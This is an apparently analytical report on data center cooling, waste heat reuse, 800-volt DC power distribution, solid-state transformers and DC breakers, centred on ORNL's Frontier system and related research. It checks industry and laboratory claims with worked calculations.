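Commercial use of two-phase cold plates has barely begun. The supplier Accelsius recently made the first commercial deployment of its IR150 rack, at a training center for data center staff, Facilities Dive reported. NVIDIA (2026) is developing a two-phase system to cool one megawatt of computers. Its cold plates have a thermal resistance below 0.01 °C per watt, so a 1,400-watt processor would run less than 14 °C hotter than the coolant. NVIDIA's simulations, based partly on measurements, gave a PUE below 1.03. As of January 2026, the company had not yet confirmed that result by experiment.

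### Frontier's warm-water system

Frontier uses cold plates in which the coolant does not boil. Heat from its 74 computing cabinets passes through three linked loops, which *ORNL Campus Sustainability and Decarbonization using Waste Heat Recovery* (Gao, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail.

The loop closest to the chips holds equal parts water and ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze. This mixture cools the CPUs, GPUs and memory. It circulates through 25 coolant distribution units, each of which serves up to three cabinets.

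Those units pass the heat to a second loop of plain water, which carries away 97% to 99% of it. Jadhav and Liu (2026) report in *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* that the second loop has three active branches, serving 14, 6 and 5 of the units. Pumps move 2,400 to 6,000 gallons a minute through the loop. In 2022 the water reached the computer at 18.9 °C on average and left it at 32.4 °C. At the top flow rate, about 380 kilograms a second, water warming by that 13.5 °C removes about 21 MW. Removing 28 MW at the same flow requires a rise of nearly 18 °C.

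The third loop runs through four cooling towers, which can release up to 40 MW of heat. Fans draw outdoor air through falling water, and the water that evaporates cools the rest. The towers can cool water below the temperature of the outdoor air, so Frontier does not need chillers. That saves more than $1 million a year in operating costs, according to McDowell, a science writer at ORNL's computing facility. ORNL calls this a "warm-water" system because a traditional chilled-water plant supplies colder water, at around 7 °C.

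Frontier's heat load ranges from roughly 8 to 28 MW in normal operation, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026). In 2022, the year ORNL brought the machine into service, Gao and colleagues recorded power use as low as 0.8 MW and as high as 27.9 MW.

The monthly average PUE in 2022 was between 1.04 and 1.10. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) reports a typical value of about 1.05 for 2023. The cooling plant and other overhead drew 0.5–1.1 MW, while the computers averaged about 12 MW. The PUE was worst when Frontier was doing little computing, because the pumps and fans kept running. The pumps in the second loop run at fixed settings, slow in winter and fast in summer, so better control software could save energy.

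The cooling system also has trouble keeping up when large jobs start or stop suddenly. Chip temperatures can change within seconds, but the cooling loops take minutes to respond, according to Grant, Bortot and colleagues (2026) in *Providing Thermal Stability for an Exascale Supercomputer*. They expect new machines to make this harder, because each generation of processors uses more power but has a lower maximum safe surface temperature. If that continues, engineers will need colder water or better cold plates just to match Frontier's current cooling performance.

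### The claim of 40% to 60%

At the institute's launch, ORNL said the energy and water used for cooling account for 40% to 60% of a data center's total energy. Water use can't be counted as a share of energy, so ORNL probably meant that cooling uses 40% to 60% of the electricity. If computers used all the rest, the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total energy divided by the energy used by the computers, would be 1.67 to 2.5.

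The same calculation turns any measured PUE into an upper limit on cooling's share:

$$\text{largest possible cooling share} = 1 - \frac{1}{\text{PUE}}$$

The overhead measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE) is an upper limit on cooling energy because it also includes lighting and power conversion. The average PUE in this year's industry survey was 1.52, and new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). In *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, Google reports a PUE of 1.09 across all its large data centers over 12 months.

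| Facilities | PUE | Most that cooling could take |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of ORNL's claim | 2.5 | 60% |
| Lower end of ORNL's claim | 1.67 | 40% |
| Survey average (Uptime Institute) | 1.52 | 34% |
| New large facilities (Uptime Institute) | 1.3 or lower | 23% or less |
| Large data centers run by Google | 1.09 | 8% |
| Frontier in 2023 (Jadhav and Liu) | About 1.05 | 5% |

Even the survey average is below ORNL's range, and it probably overstates the overhead on a typical megawatt-hour. Many of the surveyed facilities are old, and the large new ones, which each use far more electricity, are more efficient.

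The lower figure may come from earlier work at ORNL. In slides for a 2023 US Department of Energy review, ORNL researchers working with Chemours assumed an average PUE of 1.7 for air-cooled data centers and attributed all of the overhead to cooling, which would make cooling 41% of the total. Similar figures are common in the industry. Water Online's *Startup's Nuclear-Inspired Cooling System Could Make Data Centers More Sustainable* gives about a third, and a conference paper, *Integrated Energy-Thermal Simulation and Two-Phase Flow Network Modeling for Data Center Cooling*, gives 40% to 50% for "many data centers".

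A more generous reading of the claim would also count the fans inside servers, which PUE does not treat as overhead. If those fans use 10% of the servers' power, fans and overhead together would take about 41% of the electricity at a site with the average PUE of 1.52. This would support the bottom of ORNL's range for an ordinary air-cooled site, but not the top.

*Hitachi Vantara deploys low-power cooling in Netherlands* (Salivio, 2026) reports that conventional refrigeration would use an estimated 60–80 kW of electricity to remove 240 kW of heat. Cooling would then use 20% to 25% of the combined power of the computers and cooling equipment. Its share reaches 60% only at poorly run sites, such as those that overcool a half-empty room or run worn-out equipment.

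The claim therefore fits some small, old or poorly run air-cooled data centers, but not the large AI data centers that the institute mainly exists to study. Even perfect cooling could free at most 8% of the electricity at a site with Google's average PUE. That is still 8 MW at a 100 MW site, but the greater benefits of better cooling at large AI data centers will be packing chips closer together and saving water.

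### Water or electricity

Evaporation removes a lot of heat using little electricity. Evaporating a liter and a half of water removes about one kilowatt-hour of heat. If Frontier's towers removed an average load of 12 MW entirely this way, they would evaporate about 18,000 liters an hour. The real figure is somewhat lower because some of the heat warms the passing air instead, especially in winter. Operators also have to drain and replace some of the water before minerals build up.

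Kim and colleagues estimate that a one-gigawatt data center uses 3.5 billion gallons of water. Cooling it by evaporation at full power for a year would use almost exactly that much, so the estimate looks fair for a site that relies wholly on evaporation but too high for other sites.

A dry cooler avoids the evaporation. It works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outdoor air over pipes of warm water. It cannot cool the water below the temperature of the air, so on hot days the data center may have to run chillers as well. An operator can therefore save water by using more electricity, or save electricity by using more water. The usual measure of water use is water usage effectiveness, the liters a site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers consume. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 survey of company reports, found that only thirteen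 of the twenty largest operators publish company averages for both water and PUE. It cautions that the two measures are related in a complicated way, though using water on site often lowers the PUE.

A data center with a low PUE can therefore still use a lot of water. Frontier's PUE of 1.05 depends partly on its cooling towers, which evaporate water. A site that uses no water itself can still increase water use elsewhere, because it may need more electricity from power plants that evaporate water. The better choice depends on local water and power supplies. Evaporative cooling makes sense in a wet region with an overloaded grid, but not in a desert with plenty of solar power.

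Google's data centers became more efficient in 2025, but the company built so many more of them that its electricity and water use both rose to record highs, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

Hotter coolant could ease the trade-off considerably. Kim and colleagues describe a typical system today as supplying the building's loop at 30–40 °C, which a dry cooler can't do when the outdoor air is at 40 °C. The federal cooling program aimed for a supply at 55–65 °C, which a dry cooler could provide at that air temperature without water or a chiller. This works only if cold plates keep the temperature difference between chip and coolant very small, which is why NVIDIA's low thermal resistance matters. The falling temperature limits that Grant and colleagues describe would require cooler coolant.

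### Using the waste heat

Hotter coolant would also make the waste heat more useful. Frontier's water comes back at 30–38 °C, but the heating systems in nearby ORNL buildings need water at 80–90 °C. The laboratory makes that hot water with steam from gas boilers a mile away and loses about 8% of the steam's energy on the way.

Gao and colleagues studied replacing the steam with heat pumps. A heat pump works like a chiller, but its hot side is the useful one. The heat pumps would take heat from Frontier's water at about 32 °C and deliver water at 85 °C. A Carrier heat pump in the study provides about three units of heat for each unit of electricity under similar conditions.

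They compared two plans:

| | Frontier's own three-building complex | The complex and three more buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier heat pumps needed | 3 | 4 |
| Waste heat recovered per year | About 6,640 MWh | About 11,480 MWh |
| Share of the available waste heat | 18% | 31% |
| Carbon dioxide avoided per year | 858 tons | 1,483 tons |
| Savings in operating costs per year | $120,000 | $210,000 |
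| Time to pay back the investment | 4.85 years | 3.74 years |

The payback times look optimistic. Three heat pumps at $200,000 each cost $600,000, which yearly savings of $120,000 would cover in five years. That is close to the published figure, but it excludes the cost of pipes, installation and maintenance. The results also depend on the price of gas compared with electricity. In simulations, more advanced heat pumps cut the complex's heating emissions by as much as 61.4%, up from 48.5%.

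The study probably understates how much heat Frontier produces. Its percentages imply about 37,000 MWh a year, but Frontier used about 100,000 MWh of electricity in 2022, and nearly all of that must have become heat. Finding enough buildings to use the heat is harder than supplying it. Even at the lower figure, six buildings would use less than a third of the heat, and they need little heating in summer.

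This was a design study rather than a working system, although Frontier's second loop includes a branch for heat recovery. At the launch, ORNL also listed among its testbeds "thermal energy networks", which share heat and cooling among buildings. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) already uses heat from its computers to warm offices and laboratory halls and to melt snow in a courtyard, and the heat can also supply other buildings on its campus, according to its *High-Performance Computing Data Center Heat Capture and Reuse*.

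Commercial data centers have to find off-site customers for their waste heat. Sullivan (2025), a Virginia state legislator, suggested drug makers, food and drink producers and commercial laundries in a letter to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Sullivan urged PJM to give faster grid connections to data centers that reuse heat, and credited policy for making the practice common in Europe. District heating networks also help explain it. According to EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, Stockholm recovers enough data center heat for 30,000 apartments through 3,000 km of district heating pipes, a system it has been developing since the 1970s. Few American cities have such a network, and a remote AI campus may have no nearby customers for its heat.

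Kim and colleagues estimate that turning the waste heat back into electricity would recover only 2% to 11% of the energy, because its temperature is too low to drive an engine efficiently. At the prices they use, a kilowatt-hour of waste heat is worth about 4 to 5 cents for direct heating but less than 2 cents as electricity. They prefer a third use, capturing carbon dioxide from the air. At the efficiency of an existing commercial process, however, the carbon dioxide captured per kilowatt-hour of heat would earn only about 3 cents. Their much higher estimates assume an ideal process that nobody has built.

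### The dispute over boiling fluids

ORNL's most direct cooling experiments are on Opteon 2P50, a fluid that Chemours developed for two-phase immersion tanks. The joint project began in January 2023 with $500,000 from DOE and $300,000 in cost sharing, according to the US Department of Energy's *Ultra-Low GWP Refrigerants to Reduce Carbon Footprint in Data Centers* (2023).

*Pool boiling heat transfer evaluation of next-generation dielectric fluid* (2025) compared Opteon with HFE-7100, an older fluid from 3M, by boiling each on a smooth aluminum surface. Opteon's heat transfer coefficient, the rate of heat flow per square meter for each degree of difference between the surface and the liquid, was up to 59% higher. At best, the surface could therefore transfer the same heat with a 37% smaller temperature difference. Opteon's critical heat flux, above which a film of vapor covers the surface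 and its temperature rises sharply, was about 5.9% lower, so its safety margin is slightly smaller.

The researchers concluded that the fluid performs about as well as some older ones. They measured heat transfer at up to 150 kW per square meter. At that rate, a 1,400-watt processor would need a smooth surface nearly 10 cm on each side. Tank designers usually attach a porous or finned plate to add area. Chemours supplied the samples, and DOE paid for the study.

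ORNL then tested Opteon in a small commercial immersion tank while varying the heat load and the surrounding temperature. *Next Generation Heat Transfer Fluids for Two-Phase immersion cooling of Data Centers* (2025) describes how the researchers used the results to model the tank's energy efficiency. Tests in a small tank cannot show how the fluid holds up over years of repairs in a large data center.

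Chemours makes much bigger claims in Opteon's *Join us at OCP Global Summit*: up to 90% less energy for cooling, almost no water use and a building up to 60% smaller. Its evidence includes a white paper from LiquidStack, which sells liquid-cooling equipment. The 90% figure depends heavily on which cooling system is used for comparison. Cutting cooling energy by 90% at an air-cooled site with a PUE of 1.7 would lower the PUE to 1.07, still slightly worse than Frontier's. The better argument for choosing Opteon over modern liquid cooling is that it could save water.

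Critics of two-phase cooling worry about cost, leaks and pollution. Specialized fluorinated fluids cost far more than water, and an immersion tank needs a lot of fluid. Vapor can escape when technicians open the lid to repair a server, and the operator then has to buy more fluid. Many of these fluids are also PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals that includes those known as forever chemicals. Their strong carbon-fluorine bonds help make the fluids stable and hard to burn, but also let the chemicals or their breakdown products persist in water and soil for a very long time. 3M announced in 2022 that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025, which left buyers of its cooling fluids looking for a replacement.

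Opteon 2P50 is a hydrofluoroolefin (Froese, 2024, *New two-phase immersion cooling technology for EVs*). Hydrofluoroolefins contain a double bond that makes them break down fairly quickly in the air, so they cause little global warming. Chemours stresses this "ultra-low" warming effect and says the fluid can support "circularity", meaning recovery and reuse. These points reasonably address climate and partly address waste, but they do not settle whether the chemicals persist in the environment. Some hydrofluoroolefins break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which lasts a long time in water, and most fall under the OECD's broad 2021 definition of PFAS.

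Supporters have a stronger reply on leaks, because these fluids do not conduct electricity. Ozguc and colleagues point out that water leaking from a cold plate can destroy a server. Two-phase cold plates also keep the fluid in sealed pipes and need less of it than a tank does, although the pipes and fittings can still leak.

Chemours has begun a full-scale trial of Opteon 2P50 with NTT DATA and Hibiya Engineering, according to Refindustry's *Chemours, NTT DATA, and Hibiya Engineering Launch Full-Scale Trial of Opteon 2P50*. Chemours sells such fluids, so independent measurements would be especially valuable. ORNL's original project plan called for monitoring fluid losses and vapor around the tank. With a reliable loss rate in kilograms a year, operators could calculate the cost of replacement fluid, and regulators could estimate how much fluid reaches the environment.

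## Converting and distributing electricity inside a data center

At an efficient site such as Frontier, cooling adds at most about 5% to the electricity bill. A conventional data center can lose three or four times that share as it converts electricity from the grid's high voltage to the roughly one volt that a processor needs. Manufacturers want to cut some of these losses, and fit more computing into each rack, by distributing direct current at 800 volts. ORNL has built a small converter and a fast circuit breaker that could serve such systems.

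### Losses from the grid to the chip

A large data center usually takes its electricity at medium voltage, often between 12,000 and 35,000 volts. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of losses for each stage between that supply and the processor. The table applies the midpoint of each range to 100 MW bound for the computers.

| Stage | What it does | Loss at this stage | Power left |
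|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and distribution wiring | Lower the voltage to 415 or 480 volts AC | 2–3% | 97.5 MW |
| Uninterruptible power supply | Converts AC to DC and back, with batteries in between | 2–4% | 94.6 MW |
| Rack power supply | Converts AC to DC, commonly at 54 volts | 4–6% | 89.8 MW |
| Regulators next to the chip | Lower the voltage to about one volt | 8–12% | 80.9 MW |

Each percentage applies only to the power that reaches that stage, so the efficiencies multiply:

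$$0.975 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.81$$

Between 77% and 85% of the power reaches the chips, depending on where the losses fall within their ranges. NVIDIA says the end-to-end efficiency of traditional systems is below 90% in some cases, which is consistent with the losses in the first three stages, excluding the chip regulators.

Nearly half of the loss in this example occurs in those regulators. A 1,400-watt processor running at one volt needs 1,400 amperes, and even a very short path wastes energy at that current. Changing the building's distribution voltage does little to reduce this loss.

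PUE misses most of this loss, because almost three-quarters of it occurs inside the racks.

### Why high-power racks need a higher voltage

NVIDIA packs more GPUs into each rack to make them act as one large processor, because the copper cables connecting them work only over short distances. Its GB300 rack, which has 72 GPUs, draws about 120 kW, according to Lukic in *Advancing Power Distribution in Data Centers Through Solid-State Transformer (SST) Technology*. The newer Vera Rubin rack draws 190–230 kW, and Lukic lists about 600 kW for the planned Rubin Ultra.

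Current equals power divided by voltage. A 120 kW rack therefore draws

$$\frac{120{,}000}{54} \approx 2{,}200 \text{ amperes at 54 volts, or } \frac{120{,}000}{800} = 150 \text{ amperes at 800 volts}$$

A conductor turns some of the energy into heat in proportion to the square of the current:

$$P_{\text{loss}} = I^2 R$$

A conductor loses I²R of power as heat, where I is the current and R is the conductor's resistance. For the same conductor and the same power delivered, raising the voltage from 54 to 800 volts cuts this loss by a factor of (800/54)², or about 220.

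The saving in total energy is much smaller. If the busbar, the thick copper bar that distributes power inside the rack, had a resistance of 0.1 milliohm, it would waste about 490 watts at 54 volts, or 0.4% of the rack's power, and about 2 watts at 800 volts. The loss grows quickly as racks draw more power. At 54 volts, a one-megawatt rack would need 18,500 amperes, and the same bar would give off 34 kilowatts of heat.

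Designers would have to use much more copper. NVIDIA estimates that a one-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kg of copper busbar. At 200 kg each, the thousand racks in a one-gigawatt data center would need 200 metric tons, so the company's warning that they could need half a million tons must be a mistake.

The cable that brings power to the rack benefits less from the change to 800 volts DC. A 120 kW rack draws about 167 amperes in each of three wires at 415 volts AC, compared with 150 amperes in each of two wires at 800 volts DC. NVIDIA has claimed that the same conductor can carry 85% more power at 800 volts DC than at 415 volts AC, and elsewhere has claimed 157% more. The ideal gain is 67% per wire, counting only the wires that normally carry current. The strongest reason to use 800 volts is therefore the lack of space inside the rack.

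Fewer conversions also help. A building with 800-volt distribution can convert AC to DC once, near the grid connection, and connect its batteries to the DC side. It no longer needs to convert the current back to AC to send it to the racks. Lukic's slides give an overall gain of up to 5% compared with a 54-volt system.

#### A gradual changeover

NVIDIA plans for AC and DC to coexist. Huntington and Tu, in *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 NVIDIA white paper, describe several places where a data center could make the conversion:

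| Where AC becomes 800-volt DC | Approximate size | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| In a power rack beside the computing racks | 660 kW | Production from the third quarter of 2026 |
| In a power center at the end of a row | Up to 2 MW | Third quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
| In a power block for a whole data hall | 4.8 MW | For new buildings |
| In a larger block fed directly at 34,500 volts | 10 MW or more | Around 2029 |

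The first computing racks for this system still convert 800 volts to 54 at the rack and feed that to a busbar. Moving the AC equipment elsewhere frees up space, but the 220-fold reduction in busbar loss will require racks that carry 800 volts all the way to the computing trays.

In 2025 Google was working with Meta and Microsoft on a plus-or-minus 400-volt system, according to Converge Digest's *Google pushes 1 MW AI rack power architecture and liquid cooling blueprint*. One wire in such a system is 400 volts above ground and the other is 400 volts below, so the difference between them is 800 volts. Google and Microsoft have since worked with NVIDIA on a common 800-volt design. More than 80 companies are building equipment for it, according to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*.

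Udinmwen (2026) reports in *China may have just solved AI's biggest bottleneck* that the energy company Envision has put an 800-volt system into commercial operation at an AI campus in China.

Engineers are also trying to reduce losses in the last stage. One approach puts the voltage regulators directly under the processor instead of beside it, which shortens the path for the heaviest current. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, call this vertical power delivery and cite designs from Google and Infineon. Another approach lowers the voltage in fewer steps. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that direct conversion improves efficiency by only about 1% but takes up 26% less area, which matters because space next to a GPU is scarce.

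### How a solid-state transformer works

An ordinary transformer is large partly because the grid's frequency is low. Its voltage depends on

$$V = 4.44 \, f N B A$$

where f is the frequency, N the number of turns in the coil, B the peak magnetic field in the core and A the core's cross-section. At a higher frequency, a much smaller core can handle the same voltage. The grid fixes f at 60 cycles a second in the United States, but a solid-state transformer creates its own frequency in four steps:

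1. Semiconductor switches convert the incoming medium-voltage AC to DC.
2. More switches chop the DC into a square wave that reverses thousands of times a second.
3. A small transformer lowers the voltage and keeps the grid side electrically separate from the computers.
4. A final set of switches converts the output to steady DC at about 800 volts.

Raising a transformer's frequency from 60 to 20,000 cycles a second would shrink its core's cross-section 333-fold if the coil and magnetic field stayed the same. But materials that work well at high frequency can't handle such strong fields. If the field had to be five times weaker, the cross-section would shrink about 67-fold. The complete unit shrinks far less than its core because it also needs switches, capacitors, insulation and cooling.

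Switches that can withstand the full grid voltage are scarce and expensive, so designers divide the voltage among many modules. Lukic's team at North Carolina State University connected 18 modules to a three-phase, 13,200-volt supply, six per phase. The modules' inputs are in series, so each takes a share of the voltage. Their outputs are in parallel, so their currents add up at 750 volts DC.

Steps two to four often use a circuit called a dual active bridge, which has a set of switches on each side of the small transformer. Each set produces a square wave, and a controller adjusts the delay between the two waves. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Operating Simulation of Solid State Transformer-Driven Next-Generation 800 VDC Data Center*, give the power it transfers as

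$$P = \frac{V_{\text{in}} V_{\text{out}} n}{2\pi f L}\,\varphi\left(1-\frac{|\varphi|}{\pi}\right)$$

Here n is the ratio of turns in the transformer's coils, L its leakage inductance, f the switching frequency and φ the delay, expressed as an angle. Power rises from zero as the delay increases from zero to a quarter of a cycle, and reversing the delay's sign sends power back toward the grid. An ordinary transformer can't control the amount or direction of power in this way.

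In a data center, this one device can replace the transformer, the low-voltage AC equipment downstream of it, and the AC conversion in the backup supply and the racks. It does not replace the batteries or the regulators beside the chips.

Xu and colleagues simulated a 10,000-volt version using a month of operating data from a data center in China. In the simulation, it used less energy than a conventional chain with an uninterruptible power supply. The simulation could not show how often the parts would fail.

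### Products and field trials

The best public field evidence comes from a one-megawatt prototype that Lukic's group built and connected to a working utility line at an EPRI laboratory in Massachusetts. EPRI supervised the tests. According to NC State, the prototype loses about 2% of the power, compared with about 4% for a conventional transformer and rectifier. That difference would save about 2 MW at a 100 MW data center. However, the test did not involve a working data center, and a short demonstration is weak evidence about reliability over 20 years.

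A trial in San Diego should come closer to normal use. *UC San Diego to Test Innovative Power Technology for AI Data Centers* (Bruch, 2026) describes an $8.48 million project to install two solid-state transformers at the university's supercomputer center. They will convert 12,000-volt AC to 800-volt DC for 2 MW of AI computing. The team expects to halve the space the power equipment takes up and save about 25% of the energy.

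The 25% energy-saving target looks too high for a change in power conversion alone. According to Mughees and colleagues' figures, everything before the chip regulators loses only about 8% to 12% of the electricity. Even eliminating those losses would not save 25%, so the project would need savings elsewhere or a comparison with an unusually inefficient system.

Several companies are preparing products, most of them still at an early stage:

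- Enphase, a maker of solar equipment, has developed a 1.25 MW unit with a claimed efficiency of up to 98.5%. It planned a demonstration by the end of 2026 and sales in 2028, according to TaiyangNews' *Enphase Develops AI Data Center SST*. In November, Infineon agreed to supply its switches, as reported in Electronic Design's *900-V Bidirectional GaN Powers Solid-State Transformers Key to AI* (2026).
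- SolarEdge has run its conversion stage under load in a laboratory and claims over 99% efficiency for one transformer cell, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *SolarEdge develops 800 VDC power for AI data centres* (2026). A complete unit would lose more.
- Navitas and the Swiss university EPFL showed a 250 kW unit with a 3,300-volt input, described in Electronic Design's *Novel Solid-State Transformer Supports 800-V DC Power in AI Data Centers*.
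- Amperesand, which sent a speaker to ORNL's February workshop, was aiming for 30 MW of commercial installations in 2026, according to the newsletter Data Center Richness.

Huntington and Tu report that most commercial solid-state transformers accept about 15,000 volts, whereas many of the largest AI data centers distribute power at 34,500 volts. Those sites need either better insulation and protection or a conventional transformer in front of the solid-state one, and adding that transformer gives up part of the benefit. Conventional transformers with rectifiers are therefore a practical choice for the first 800-volt data halls.

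### Why direct current is hard to interrupt

When a switch opens under load, current can keep flowing through the air between its contacts as an arc. On a 60-hertz grid, AC falls to zero 120 times a second, and the arc can go out at each zero. DC does not fall to zero on its own, so the breaker has to force the current to zero.

The breaker also has to act quickly. In a short circuit, the current initially rises at a rate equal to the voltage divided by the circuit's inductance. At 800 volts and 140 microhenries, the inductance of the line inductor in ORNL's breaker, it would rise by 5.7 amperes every microsecond, or nearly 290 amperes in 50 microseconds. Huntington and Tu report that a mechanical breaker may take up to 20 milliseconds. If the current kept rising at the same rate, it would exceed 100,000 amperes in that time, although resistance and the limits of the power source would normally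 stop the rise much earlier.

#### ORNL's semiconductor breaker

ORNL built its breaker around a thyristor, an old and fairly cheap type of semiconductor switch. A small signal turns a thyristor on, but it then keeps conducting until its current falls almost to zero. *SCR-based Medium Voltage DC Solid-State Circuit Breaker* explains how Kandula and Magri Kimpara forced the thyristor off.

In normal operation, current flows through the main thyristor. To interrupt the current, the controller turns on a second thyristor, which connects a charged capacitor. The capacitor draws current away from the main thyristor and holds a reverse voltage across it while the thyristor recovers its ability to block. The remaining current then charges the capacitor to the supply voltage and stops.

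Kandula and Magri Kimpara designed the prototype breaker for 1,500 volts and 300 amperes. At 1,200 volts and 100 amperes, it took 46 microseconds to turn off. The main thyristor's current took 10 microseconds to reach zero, and the thyristor took another 36 to recover. At 900 volts and 200 amperes, the breaker turned off in less than 50 microseconds. Earlier thyristor breakers needed 200 to 300 microseconds.

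These times measure how soon a fault current would stop growing, and some current kept flowing for about 0.4 milliseconds after that. The tests also began with a command, so a real breaker would need extra time to detect the fault.

The researchers interrupted an ordinary load current because their equipment could not produce a real short circuit. They tested the full rating only in simulation. A short circuit would be harder to interrupt, because the rising current would drain the capacitor faster and leave the main thyristor less time to recover.

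The breaker wastes little power in normal use. The thyristor drops about 1.5 volts at 300 amperes, which is 0.1% of a 1,500-volt supply and would be about 0.2% at 800 volts.

T&D World's *DOE’s Oak Ridge Lab Advances Semiconductor-Based Breakers for Future DC Power Systems* (2025) later reported a higher test voltage, with a breaker interrupting current at 1,400 volts in under 50 microseconds. ORNL also connected several breakers in series and tested them at up to 1,800 volts. Dividing the voltage evenly among them is difficult, and a breaker that takes too much could fail and overload the others. ORNL eventually wants to reach 10,000 volts.

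A single breaker already has enough voltage capacity for an 800-volt data hall. The larger series would be useful for medium-voltage DC lines between buildings or from a power plant. For data centers, a short-circuit test at 800 volts would be more valuable than a higher voltage record.

### ORNL's converters and test equipment

ORNL has also built a 7 kW converter with gallium nitride, a semiconductor that can lose less energy than silicon each time it switches. ROHM Semiconductor supplied devices that switch 10 to 20 times faster than silicon, according to ORNL's *New semiconductor building blocks make power converters smaller, more affordable*. With faster switching, the converter stores less energy in each cycle, so its transformer and other magnetic parts can be smaller.

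The circuit is an LLC converter, named for the two inductors and one capacitor that make its current rise and fall smoothly. This lets engineers operate the switches when there is little voltage across them, which reduces energy loss. ORNL measured the converter's efficiency at GRID-C, its grid research center, but the announcement doesn't include the figure, so outsiders cannot compare it with commercial products.

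Prasad Kandula, who leads the work, expects data centers to need four to eight such converters for each server. The eight GPUs in one of Lux's servers draw about 11 kW, which two 7 kW converters could supply. Kandula's higher estimate would make sense for denser servers, smaller converters or systems with spares.

GRID-C has larger equipment for testing whole power systems. In slides on the laboratory's work, Chinthavali (2022) describes a hub that joins 1,000-volt DC and 480-volt AC circuits through three DC converters and one that connects DC to AC. Researchers can use such a hub to see how converters affect one another when a load suddenly changes. An 800-volt data center would have many converters on the same line, and they can become unstable together even if each works well alone.

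The same slides describe a silicon carbide converter built with 10,000-volt devices. It takes 6,000 to 7,000 volts DC at up to 10 amperes, or 60–70 kW. Using devices rated for 10,000 volts could reduce the number of modules in a solid-state transformer.

ORNL's most direct work toward larger systems is a set of standard 75 kVA converters. Chinthavali (2023) presents them as building blocks for a "solid state power substation", with 480 volts on the AC side and 500 to 1,000 volts on the DC side. About 14 would provide one megawatt to an ideal load, for which 75 kVA equals 75 kW. Their DC voltage range suits an 800-volt system, but they would still need a transformer to connect to a medium-voltage line.

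These projects give the institute useful parts and test equipment, but not yet a megawatt-scale power supply for an AI data center. NC State's prototype is closer to that, and GRID-C could help by testing commercial units from different makers on the same DC line.

### The case against a quick change

Safety rules for 800-volt distribution are still incomplete. Power racks, which keep the new voltage close to the computers, can be certified under existing rules. Larger systems also need approved breakers, connectors and overhead power lines, and inspectors who know how to check them. Song and colleagues list two forthcoming guides to solid-state transformers, from the engineering bodies IEEE and CIGRE. In July 2026, NVIDIA and its partners had reached only version 0.3 of their own transformer specification.

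The grounding method is undecided. Connecting one wire firmly to the ground makes a fault easy to detect but allows a large current to flow. If both wires are left ungrounded, the first fault draws little current but is hard to find. A compromise connects the midpoint of the supply to the ground through large resistors. Huntington and Tu favor some of its features but leave the choice to further studies.

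DC has some safety advantages. Converters can limit the current they feed into a fault, whereas a strong AC grid may supply much more. NVIDIA's planned connectors also carry no power until a technician locks them in place, and they switch off before they can be unlocked. The remaining danger is a loose connection under load, which can produce a steady arc without drawing enough current to trip a normal breaker, so the system needs separate arc detectors.

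Cost and reliability are harder to judge without long-term use. Idaho National Laboratory's *Solid State Transformers* gives the technology the highest readiness rating, 9 out of 9, but bases that rating on components used for decades. It also lists high prices and lower reliability than ordinary transformers as drawbacks. Solid-state models have many more parts, and utilities have fewer technicians who can repair them. Operators can install spare modules, but these add cost.

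*Solid-State Transformers and the AI Factory*, published in the newsletter jasonagee, estimates that a solid-state transformer system costs 1.4 to 1.6 times as much as a conventional system. The comparison includes batteries, DC switchgear and control software, so it does not isolate the cost of the transformer.

The energy saved by switching to DC also depends on the efficiency of the existing AC system. A new DC system with a 98% efficient solid-state transformer and a 98% efficient converter in each rack would deliver about 96% of the power to the chip regulators, compared with 88% to 92% in the conventional chain. But many modern backup supplies can operate at about 99% efficiency by letting grid power bypass their converters. An AC system with such a backup supply, 2% distribution losses and a 97.5% efficient rack supply would deliver nearly 95%, reducing the DC system's advantage to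 less than 1.5 percentage points.

At a 100 MW site, that still amounts to more than a megawatt, but it may not justify replacing equipment that works. Even ABB, which is developing 800-volt systems with NVIDIA, considers AC well suited to older data centers that mainly use CPUs. The case for DC is much stronger in a new building with racks of several hundred kilowatts, where the copper and conversion equipment for an AC design would take up space needed for the computers.

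## Connecting data centers to the power grid

The batteries and converters that protect a data center's computers from problems on the grid can also disrupt the grid. When a power line failed in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, nearby data centers switched to their own backup supplies, which took about 3,800 MW of demand off the grid in roughly two minutes. Nobody else lost power, but grid operators had to act quickly to bring voltage and frequency back to normal. Large AI sites can also disturb the grid in normal operation, because their demand swings during training. New sites may also wait years for a connection.

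### How frequency shows the balance

The generators in most power plants turn in step. In the United States they produce alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If customers use more electricity than the plants produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls. If customers suddenly use less, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. A good frequency meter plugged into a wall socket can therefore show whether supply and demand match across a whole region.

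The speed of the change depends on how much energy the machines hold. Engineers use an inertia constant, H, which is the number of seconds for which the machines could supply their full rated power, S, from their motion alone. The stored energy is H times S. It grows with the square of the machines' speed, so a 1% change in speed changes it by about 2%, which is where the 2 in the following formula comes from:

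$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0 \, \Delta P}{2 H S}$$

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the gap between supply and demand. Suppose 500 MW of load disconnects from a system with 100,000 MW of generators and an H of 4 seconds. The frequency starts to rise at

$$\frac{60 \times 500}{2 \times 4 \times 100{,}000} \approx 0.04 \text{ Hz per second}$$

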